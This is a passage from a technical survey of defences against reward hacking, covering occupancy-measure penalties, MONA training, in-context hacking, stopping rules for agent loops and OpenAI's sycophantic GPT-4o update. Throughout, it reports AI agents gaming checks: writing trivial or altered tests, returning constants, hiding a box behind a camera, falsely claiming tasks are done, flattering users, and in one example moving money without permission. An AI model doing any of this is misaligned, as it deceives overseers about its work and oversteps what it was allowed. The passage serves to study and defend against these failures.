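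*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a quantiliser that needs no trusted distribution. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state, then picks at random among the states where it saw a high reward, and stays there. If only a few states show a false reward, the agent will probably pick one whose high reward is real. But it has to visit the bad states too, so the method suits only settings where one visit does little damage.

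### Penalising where the agent ends up

The limits so far compare the probabilities of actions or of whole plans. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that, for agents acting over many steps, developers should instead limit changes in the occupancy measure. Their theorem uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is calculated by dividing the occupancy of each state and action under the new policy by its occupancy under the base policy, averaging these ratios over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1.

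Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the situations that the base policy meets. Measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the developer can't rule out a loss. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that does something the base policy never does.

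Training raised the coding agent's chance of altering the tests from 0.1% to 1% per action. The χ² divergence between its occupancy measures before and after training is about 2.25, but it would be only 0.08 if each alteration undid itself at once. A penalty on action probabilities is instead larger for these harmless alterations (1.4 nats per run) than for the lasting ones (0.9 nats), because the agent chooses whether to alter intact tests more often when they are always restored. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

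In their insulin simulation, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. An agent trained on it gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, so its actions looked similar, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

They prefer χ² to KL because it penalises rare behaviour more heavily. If the agent visits a situation 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, each visit counts for ln 1,000, or 6.9, in the KL divergence and about 1,000 in χ². The heavier penalty also helps with heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite. The four policies in the earlier table have KL divergences that shrink towards zero, but their χ² divergences are about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty on the occupancy measure would have the same weakness as one on actions.

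Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and in RLHF. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the tomato proxy rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. In all five settings, optimising the proxy without a penalty led to a much lower true reward than the base policy's.

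The next table shows how much of the available gain each penalty recovered. Zero means no better than the base policy, and 100% means as good as an agent trained directly on the true reward. (These percentages are calculated from their median results. They did not train on the true reward in RLHF, because their stand-in for it could also be hacked.)

| Simulation | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited |
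|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 84% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 11% |
| Insulin | −3% | 86% |
| Tomatoes | 18% | 124% |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but in two simulations the action penalty did so by keeping the agent about where it started. The occupancy penalty recovered most of the gain in three of the four simulations. It recovered little in the pandemic simulation, though a KL penalty on the states visited, ignoring actions, recovered 21%.

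In the traffic simulation, a χ² penalty on states alone barely beat the base policy. In RLHF, where each answer counts as a single action and the two approaches are equivalent, χ² scored 16.94 and KL 16.81. The KL results varied by 0.27 between repeated runs, so the gap is too small to justify switching from KL to χ². All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer can find only with an independent check. Occupancy penalties did work over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice would do less harm.

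Calculating the occupancy penalty is harder too, because it takes a separately trained classifier like the one that Liu and colleagues used.

### Moving the reference

Any limit on distance from the base policy also blocks good behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found this problem in text-to-image models in *GARDO*. When they used legible lettering as the proxy, ordinary training produced noisy, blurred pictures. A KL penalty reduced the hacking, but as the model improved, the penalty outgrew the reward and learning slowed.

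They changed the penalty to apply only to the roughly 10% of images that the proxy rates much more highly than two other reward models do, and they periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. They report less hacking, as judged by measures the model was not trained on, without slower learning. But the penalty misses images that all the reward models overrate, just as an ensemble misses errors that its members share.

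Moving the reference policy also allows drift, just as measuring the limit from each new version does. Suppose an event starts with a probability of one in a million, and the developer moves the reference when that probability reaches 1% and again when it reaches 50%. By the time the event is certain, the divergences measured from each successive reference add up to 2.4 nats, while the divergence from the original base policy is 13.8 nats. A developer who moves the reference to keep training efficient should therefore also measure the divergence from the original, and use it to decide when to stop training.

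## Rewarding each step without its later consequences

A KL penalty discourages any movement away from the base policy. Another safeguard allows this movement but changes which rewards count towards each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if high rewards follow later in the task, so an agent can learn to spend early steps preparing a hack. If training ignores those later rewards, they no longer reinforce the preparation.

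Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. They called it MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", where "myopic" means short-sighted.

### Hacks that need several steps

In multi-step reward hacking, no step earns the reward on its own. For example, a coding agent might copy the test file, loosen the copy, and redirect the checker to it. Copying the file doesn't help the agent pass, and neither does loosening a copy that nobody runs or redirecting the checker to an unaltered copy.

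Farquhar and colleagues argue that multi-step hacks are harder to catch than single-step ones because there are many more possible sequences than single actions, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations no reviewer has seen before.

Many small steps can add up to harm even when each is rewarded separately. For example, an agent might add thirty special cases to its code, each of which makes one more test pass. MONA does not target this, because it is a series of single-step hacks rather than multi-step hacking in the sense used here.

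### The objective

Write rᵢ for the reward at step i of a task with T steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action at step i that maximises

rᵢ + expected value of (rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + … + r_T),

sometimes giving later rewards less weight. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's forecast, Aᵢ, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

rᵢ + Aᵢ.

The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. In practice, the developer does the following:

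1. Decide what counts as one step.
2. Let the agent carry out whole tasks, then cut the record of each task into separate steps.
3. Have the overseer score each step for its expected usefulness.
4. Reinforce each step according to its own reward and approval only.

The overseer can be a person, a reward model or a hand-written rule. The agent may also explain why its step is a good idea, but that gives it another way to win undeserved approval.

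### The incentive argument

Theorem 3.1 of the paper compares what an agent has an incentive to control under each of the two methods. It uses a diagram in which arrows run from each decision to the things it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the decision.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Its choice of tests affects which code passes, and so the code's score. Ordinary training counts that score towards the choice of tests. Under MONA, the tests still affect the score, but the score doesn't count towards the choice of tests. The theorem states that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states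 and rewards.

Because MONA still rewards approval, the agent can gain by making a step look more useful than it is. The theorem also describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained model does. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model might pursue hacks because of a "character" it acquired in other ways. The diagram also doesn't show that a language model uses the same parameters at every step, so reinforcing one step can change its behaviour at another.

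An agent can also complete a long hack by accident if every step towards it happens to look good, so Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that MONA rules out multi-step hacks. They also give a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, so a shorter horizon doesn't always lower the total reward.

### The test-writing experiment

In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote a solution while able to see those tests. A fixed copy of the same model scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output correct, but did not score whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score.

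Both methods used exactly these scores, and the test score served as the approval. The only difference was whether the code score also reinforced the test-writing step. Suppose that the agent's code passes 70% of a varied set of correct tests, but passes every time if the ten tests are copies of one easy test. Leaving out the length penalty, the credit for the first step is:

| Tests the agent writes | Ordinary training | MONA |
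|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds and assessed the true reward with separate, high-quality tests. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did badly on the separate tests, where MONA's did much better. The MONA agents also tried out easy tests during training, but training did not reinforce this.

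The hack developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better code than at the start, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word, its tests contained only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent's included whole sentences. By about step 500, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on code that returned a constant.

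The length penalty made this hack unusually rewarding, and Farquhar and colleagues think it probably strengthened the behaviour. Typical answers lost between 0.2 and 1.0 points for length, while a function that returns its input is about 35 characters long and loses 0.07. By writing easy tests, the agent could therefore avoid losing up to 0.9 points for length, and would also find the tests easier to pass.

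The model was also told to act as a "bad programmer", because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it much. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to hacking, while MONA avoided the hack but taught the agent nothing new. The experiment is therefore good evidence that withholding later rewards can prevent a multi-step hack, but it provides little evidence of how well MONA improves an already capable agent.

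In a second two-step task, reviewing loan applications, ordinary training taught the agent to rely on information it was supposed to ignore, and MONA did not. Another experiment, with bidding agents, was inconclusive because ordinary training never converged on the collusion the researchers expected.

### The camera gridworld

A simulated grid allowed longer tasks. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point and each move costs 0.01. The agent can use a box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes into the hole. The designers' intended reward gives 1 point for the first box but deducts 1 for the second. With invented numbers of moves, the totals are:

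| Behaviour | Moves | Measured reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Block the camera and push in both | 20 | 1.80 | −0.20 |

The approval came from a simulated overseer that forecast the intended reward, assuming the agent would go on to finish the task properly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. This analysis confirms the published result using the original data, not an independent training run.

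MONA could also remove the hack after an agent had learned it. Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA replaced this with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch took.

The grid experiment also included settings between MONA and ordinary training, in which each action gets credit for rewards over the next few steps plus the overseer's forecast. Longer horizons tended to improve performance, but they also made the agent more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. In a real task, the developer won't know how many steps a hack needs, so they have to guess the horizon cautiously.

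### What the approval may depend on

Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's forecasts to test how accurate the approval has to be. As the errors grew, the short-sighted agent did the task less reliably and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizon. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task but hacked less than with very noisy approval.

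Random errors are a mild test because they don't consistently favour any behaviour. If an overseer always overrates a certain kind of step, the agent can learn to take that step more often.

More accurate forecasts can even be dangerous if they predict the measured reward rather than the intended one. The paper proves that if the overseer perfectly forecasts the measured reward under the best possible play, MONA finds the policy with the highest measured reward. When the reward is flawed, that policy may be the hack. In the gridworld, MONA was safe because the overseer forecast the intended reward.

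Hacking can return if approval is based on real results, for example by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using its score. This happened when the researchers tried it in the loan task, because the agent learned to choose first steps that influenced the frozen model's decisions. In the test-writing example, if a frozen model passes 70% of varied tests and all the easy ones, the first step's credit is again 0.8 for varied tests and 1.1 for easy ones, so easy tests still earn more.

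Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to produce approval by how much they expect each to protect against hacking. In the most restrictive, the overseer asks whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the step will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. A more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market, could approve strategies the overseer doesn't understand, but it might also predict a successful hack and count it as success. Having the overseer finish the task in a simulator is riskier still. If the overseer finishes it in the real environment and rewards the result exactly as ordinary training would, MONA offers no protection.

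### Later tests and alternatives

Heath also tried replacing the gridworld's perfect overseer with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best run showed no hacking, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

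Heath suggests that the agent may not have learned enough to hack. The runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. The main results table compares the learned overseer with full-length ordinary training, so it can't show whether the agent would have hacked in the short runs without MONA. The learned overseer also needs examples of hacks to learn from, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise hacks.

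The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deception by agents, and rewards for individual tool calls as a way to check an agent's process. Step rewards are not enough by themselves. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, ordinary agents received the same step rewards as the MONA agents and still hacked, because training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

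Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a related problem when a model scored each step of a mathematical solution. Suppose the scores are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5. Adding up all five credits the first step with 2.3, although the solution goes wrong at the fourth step. Training with such sums collapsed almost at once, and models learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem.

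Their remedy gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps zero. In the example, the first four steps get −0.6 and the fifth gets 0. This method matched training on checked final answers in about 30% of the training steps. But it still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, so a hack in which every step scores well would still be rewarded. The researchers also saw a different hack, in which the model wrote answers with only one step or none.

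### What counts as a step

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the test-writing task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test input and returns the stored answer. Similarly, an assistant could still flatter users within a single reply.

MONA's protection therefore depends on the size of a step. If a whole coding session is one step, the agent can copy the tests, loosen them and redirect the checker within that step, and MONA does not prevent this. If each command is a step, an overseer can refuse to approve the one that loosens the tests. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but small enough that the agent cannot do unacceptable harm in a single step.

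Smaller steps also need more judgements. Ten thousand training tasks with 200 commands each would need two million approvals, so a developer would probably have to use a model as the overseer. The agent could then exploit that model's errors, as it could with any other reward model.

MONA can also reduce performance, because the agent gets no credit for good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so MONA would have struggled to teach it. This matters less if the overseer only needs to recognise good steps, not invent them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly forecasts how well a given expert would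 do from the next step onwards, MONA earns at least as much measured reward as the expert.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems. They expected developers to be able to detect hacks and correct the reward before serious harm, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor. In such cases, ordinary training against a monitor can teach the agent to avoid detection.

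The case for waiting has weakened since then, because GPT-5.6 Sol used a multi-step hack in METR's tests. METR detected the hack, though, which is consistent with the advice to rely on monitoring first.

### Why drift across updates remains

MONA limits how far ahead the agent optimises each action within a task. It does not limit how much the policy can change over many training updates, because its objective does not compare the current policy with the base policy. Suppose the overseer slightly overrates steps that come with a confident explanation. Each update can then make the explanations a little more confident, and the overseer approves every step. Approval is a proxy that can be overoptimised, so a developer using MONA still needs an independent check and a stopping rule.

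Choosing between versions can also bring back the incentive that MONA removes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested agents that were supposed to care only about their immediate reward. In one game, an agent could give up some reward now to get more in the next round. A short-sighted agent should never do this, and agents trained with simple learning methods didn't. But some agents began to do it when an outer program repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. The outer program compared results over many rounds, so it could favour agents that gave up reward early and earned more later.

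Rotating the agents among copies of the environment fixed the problem in the simple tests, because an agent no longer benefited from its own investment. It did not work well in a simulation of content recommendation.

A developer can make the same mistake by training several versions with MONA and keeping the one with the highest total score. In the test-writing example, suppose three versions happen to write easy tests in 1%, 2% and 5% of tasks. Their average scores would be 0.803, 0.806 and 0.815, so the developer would keep the version that hacks most. Each further round of selection would also favour easy tests, even though no training update rewarded them. Comparing the versions on tests that the agent did not write would remove that advantage.

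## When an agent at work on a task should stop

MONA changes what training reinforces, but it doesn't limit what a trained agent does during a task. Each attempt and its score are added to the agent's context, which is enough for reward hacking to develop even though the parameters stay fixed.

### Reward hacking without training

Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt called this *in-context reward hacking* in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). They described two feedback loops. In *output refinement*, a model keeps revising its work based on how earlier versions performed. For example, an agent writing Twitter posts can make each one more controversial than the last, which raises both engagement and toxicity. In *policy refinement*, the model changes its approach after an obstacle. If a payment fails for lack of funds, the agent may move money from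 another account without permission. A test with one prompt and one answer does not detect either loop.

*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related loop on newer models. In each of 184 programming problems, it swapped the expected outputs of two test cases, so that no correct program could pass either. A model wrote a program, saw one failing test, and revised it up to eight times. Separate hidden tests, all correct, supplied the true reward.

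All six models got worse as they revised, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of them fell furthest at the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it kept improving when the tests were correct. GPT-5 went back and forth, changing its program to suit a wrong test and then undoing the change when a correct test failed.

Few of the bad revisions looked like cheating. In most models, 40% to 70% of the errors came from programs that had drifted into solving a different problem, and hard-coded answers were relatively rare. Reinforcement learning raised the number of hacks from 229 to 855 in one model with 8 billion parameters. The number fell to 85 when the researchers added wrong tests to the training data, but the model then did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, apparently because it had become slower to accept correct feedback.

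An agent that submitted its first program would have done better on these problems, but worse on ordinary ones. With correct tests, one trained model solved 26.8% of problems at the first attempt, 34.9% after three revisions and 38.5% after eight. The first three revisions added an average of about 2.7 percentage points each, and the next five about 0.7. The researchers planted the wrong tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often real test suites mislead an agent in this way.

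### When the agent decides that it has finished

Many agents work in a loop that ends when the agent reports success, but that report is weak evidence that the task is done. In the long coding tasks of *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents reported a step as complete, without naming any shortcoming, in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. If half of all steps pass, such a report raises the chance that the step passed from 50% to only 58%. Agents gave lack of time as a reason for stopping in only 3% of failed steps.

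False reports are common elsewhere too. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), they accounted for 75.8% of failures on tasks in personal apps among agents that state explicitly when they have finished, with rates for individual models ranging from 13% to 89%. A report can be false even when the tests pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" but had sent its changes to the wrong copy of the project, leaving the contribution it was supposed to update unchanged.

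Retrying increases the risk that unfinished work is accepted. Suppose an agent can't finish a job, and the check wrongly passes each attempt with an independent probability of 10%. If the agent makes up to ten attempts and stops at the first pass, the probability of a false pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Agents can finish many jobs, so the developer has to weigh real successes against false ones. In the table's hypothetical example, the agent cannot finish 200 of 1,000 jobs, it has a 50% chance of finishing each of the others on every attempt, and finished work always passes.

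| Chance that unfinished work passes | Attempts allowed | Jobs finished | Jobs falsely passed | Jobs left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 400 | 60 | 540 |
| 10% | 3 | 661 | 120 | 219 |
| 10% | 10 | 727 | 203 | 70 |
| 1% | 3 | 696 | 13 | 291 |
| 1% | 10 | 791 | 27 | 182 |

With the 10% check, raising the limit from three attempts to ten leads to 66 more finished jobs and 83 more false passes. With the 1% check, the same change leads to 95 more finished jobs and 14 more false passes. How many retries a developer should allow therefore depends on the quality of the check.

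These figures treat every attempt as independent. If the check wrongly passes bad work on the same 10% of jobs each time, ten attempts end in a false pass only 10% of the time. But an agent that learns from each rejection what the check looks for could get a false pass more than 65% of the time. Real successes may also come more slowly than the table shows. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites an analysis of software repair tasks in which assuming independent retries overestimated success within three attempts by 17.4 points.

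### A second model as judge

Letting another model decide whether the task is done removes some of the errors. In the robot tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex claimed completion in 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts. A fresh model, shown only the final images the agents had already received, caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Roughly 24% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 14% of Codex's would still have passed as complete, which is worse than the 10% check in the table.

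Better scoring instructions may not bring a model's ratings into line with expert ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compared the two on the code quality of 54 projects. Four rounds of refining the instructions brought no improvement. Making the model write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement by 9.3 percentage points, but to only 28 of the 54 projects. An agent revising its work to raise such a rating would still have many errors to exploit.

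### What an outside measurement changed

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's changes. The agent had six cycles to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access computed the number of sign-ups from four features of the site, such as page size and the number of steps in the form.

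In the first arrangement, the agent decided whether to accept its own changes. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, with instructions to reject by default. The third kept only changes that raised sign-ups in the simulator. The starting site averaged 33.3 sign-ups.

| Who decides | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected | Sign-ups at the peak | Sign-ups at the end |
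|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. In one run that relied on the agent's own verdict, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 over three cycles as the agent removed needless steps and rewrote the page. It then added three elements that marketing advice would recommend, including a customer quote, and sign-ups fell to 91. Each change looked reasonable, but stopping after the third cycle would have been best.

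The stronger model could read everything the agent had written, but none of it showed which features these visitors responded to. Park and Choi also ran a task where success could be judged from the files, such as by whether a form had an email field. The same model made no errors on that task, while half the changes the agent accepted on its own judgment brought no gain. So a second model can be a good check when the evidence is in the work.

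The outside measurement helped by filtering out bad ideas and keeping the best version so far. It didn't improve the ideas themselves, since 56% were unhelpful in every arrangement. It worked almost as well when the agent learned only whether a change had passed, ending with 110.0 sign-ups compared with 113.0 when the agent also saw the numbers. A developer can therefore tell the agent very little about the check, which leaves it less to exploit.

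This was a pilot with three runs per arrangement and one agent, so the size of the differences is uncertain. The simulator has a perfect record by definition, because its results were used both to make the decision and to define success. In a real business, sign-ups would be a proxy. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, the change counted as an improvement in the simulator, but the stronger model flagged that the extra sign-ups would be unverified. Park and Choi's scoring treats that objection as an error, though a site owner might well agree with it.

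### Judgement that worsens as successes accumulate

An agent might instead stop when it expects no further gain. Ji and Ding (2026) found in *Rehearse* that such forecasts can become less reliable as the work proceeds. They studied automated research loops, in which an agent proposes a change to a machine-learning program, trains the model, and keeps the change if the measured score improves. In public records of such loops, the share of helpful changes fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on, and the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

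Ji and Ding gave a language model pairs of proposed changes with known results and asked which change in each pair was better. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a verdict only when the two answers agreed. When the loop had accepted few changes, 82.8% of verdicts were right. After three or more successes, the model reached a verdict on more pairs (85%, up from 76%), but only 56.9% of its verdicts were right, little better than guessing.

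Showing the model a few similar past attempts and whether each had worked raised the late accuracy to 83.5%. In 100 late comparisons, the model would be right 48 times and wrong 37 times without this memory, and right 64 times and wrong 13 times with it. It would also decline to answer more often with the memory. Showing it the whole history helped less, raising accuracy to 70.8%, and adding explanations of past failures reduced the benefit.

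The researchers then used the method to choose which changes to test in live loops. Over 100 experiments per run, the average improvement on a small language model rose from 7.1% to 10.7%. Ranking five candidates takes 20 calls to the judging model, which is little compute compared with a training run. The researchers did not assign the number of successes at random, so the late comparisons may also have been harder for unrelated reasons.

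The method may increase the risk of reward hacking, because finding higher scores with the same number of experiments means optimising the score harder. These experiments did not measure whether a separate true reward also rose. Late gains averaged 0.3%, so some accepted changes may have scored higher because of noise, as in Hu and Tang's loops. A better memory is a reason to trust the agent's choice of what to try next, but the decision to continue still needs an independent check.

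### Stopping rules for long reasoning

Work on reasoning models gives less support to early stopping. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning on maths problems. Stopping a chain early helps only if the model's current answer is more likely to be right than its final one, so a forecast of final success is not enough to decide when to stop. For example, if two chains each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but their current answers are 75% and 25% likely to be right, the model should stop the first and continue the second.

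The researchers tested how much any stopping rule could gain by using an *oracle*, a rule that uses the right answers to stop each chain at its best point. The oracle raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 77.5% to 80.0% for one with 7 billion, while saving 39% of the tokens. Each gain is two more problems solved, out of 110 for the smaller model and 80 for the larger. None of the 44 practical configurations tested on the smaller model, or the 21 tested on the larger one, raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. The test was unfair to some published rules because the researchers recorded the models' answers only every 512 tokens.

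The oracle gained little because continuing rarely did harm. At 379 points where the smaller model had a correct answer, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with most of the loss on a few problems. The model also usually recovered when the researchers inserted a wrong answer into its reasoning. It was correct 32.2% of the time when it answered immediately and 93.6% of the time when it continued reasoning.

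The two-point limit does not carry over to reward hacking, because no score was pulling these models towards a wrong answer. Further reasoning gave them a chance to notice a mistake, whereas a wrong test keeps rejecting the correct program. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one model fell from 47.0% correct to 41.4% over eight revisions. Submitting the first program would have gained 5.6 points, more than twice the oracle's best gain. Zhou and colleagues extend their equations to agents that revise their work or rewrite their own code, but they report no data for either.

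Their warning about averages does apply to revising agents. Suppose an agent's work is correct on seven of ten tasks. Four of the correct ones are easy and finish early, so three of the remaining six are correct. Accuracy among unfinished tasks has dropped from 70% to 50%, although no answer has changed. To find out when revision starts to do harm, a developer must follow the same tasks throughout. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, much of the reported harm from long reasoning came from this effect.

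The study's results also support simple limits. A learned alarm that stopped a chain when it predicted the answer was getting worse did no better than a fixed cut-off that used the same amount of compute.

### A rule for a single task

A developer can combine these results into a procedure:

1. Before the task starts, set a maximum number of revisions and a spending limit. Six revisions would be a cautious start.
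2. Run an independent check at fixed intervals, for example after every second revision. The agent must be unable to read or change the check, and should learn only whether the work passed.
3. Save every version. Stop when one passes, or when the limit is reached, and keep the version that did best on the independent check. In Zhao and colleagues' compiler task, this would have favoured the real compiler over the lookup table.
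4. Hand the work to a person if a condition below applies.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) uses a similar design, with spending limits set before the run and a completion check that the agent can't write to. It cautions that the developer still has to measure how often the check accepts bad work. Checking less often also gives unfinished work fewer chances to pass. If the check accepts bad work 10% of the time, a run of six revisions on an impossible job would end in a false completion 47% of the time with a check after every revision, compared with 27% with a check after every second revision.

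The developer can set the revision limit from evidence by letting the agent make ten revisions on each of 100 sample tasks, scoring every version with the independent check, and seeing where the share of correct work stops rising. This takes 1,000 revisions and about as many checks. The limit should be lower if the visible tests may contain errors.

The agent should hand over to a person when:

- it reaches the limit without passing the independent check
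- a test contradicts the written instructions, as in Chen and colleagues' problems
- it wants to change the tests or its own permissions, or to take an action that can't be undone
- its visible score rises between two checks while the independent result gets worse
- its own tools report a fault that it proposes to ignore.

The last condition comes from a case in *Multi-step SWE* in which Claude Fable 5.1 judged 11 methods acceptable after its own type checker had flagged them. None of these studies tested the conditions together, so a developer should record how often each one leads to a useful intervention.

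Each part of the procedure has a cost:

| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| Revision limit | Loses some late successes, 66 to 95 per 1,000 jobs in the earlier example when the limit is three attempts instead of ten |
| Independent check | Someone must build and maintain it, and showing that it wrongly passes under 1% of unfinished work takes about 300 unfinished jobs with no false pass |
| Telling the agent only pass or fail | The agent loses information that might help it, though Park and Choi saw little difference |
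| Handing over | At 15 minutes per job, 291 handovers take about 73 hours, compared with about 46 hours for 182 |

The developer can set the limit on attempts by comparing how bad a false pass is with how bad a handover is. In the earlier example with the 10% check, moving from three attempts to ten avoids 149 handovers and adds 83 false passes. Ignoring computing costs, that is worthwhile only if a false pass is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a handover. With the 1% check, the threshold is about 8 times.

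## Accepting a series of new versions

Each new version of an AI system is usually built from the one before it, so a fault accepted in one version can persist through many later ones. A new version may change the model itself or its *harness* (the prompts, tools and code that surround a model and control what it does). Someone has to accept or reject each candidate, and the usual argument for accepting one is that it scores higher than the current version.

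### Changes that each looked good

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

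The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary reward deducts 1 point for a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points for one. With any one change, a flattering answer still loses 0.6 points. With all three, it gains 0.2 points, so training starts to reinforce flattery, although testing each change separately would have shown no problem.

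The combined model generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which the update had just started using as a training signal, so it was only partly an independent check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

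In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that AI researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that OpenAI had added complexity to its training faster than it had extended its tests. He sees the episode partly as ordinary overoptimisation of a reward model trained on the thumbs data. This is his inference, because OpenAI did not say how it turned the data into a reward. OpenAI also did not report testing the update with each change removed in turn, so its explanation of the cause remains tentative.

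OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy.

### A habit that passed from model to model

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The level did not look especially alarming at the time, but mentions of these creatures increased again with GPT-5.4.

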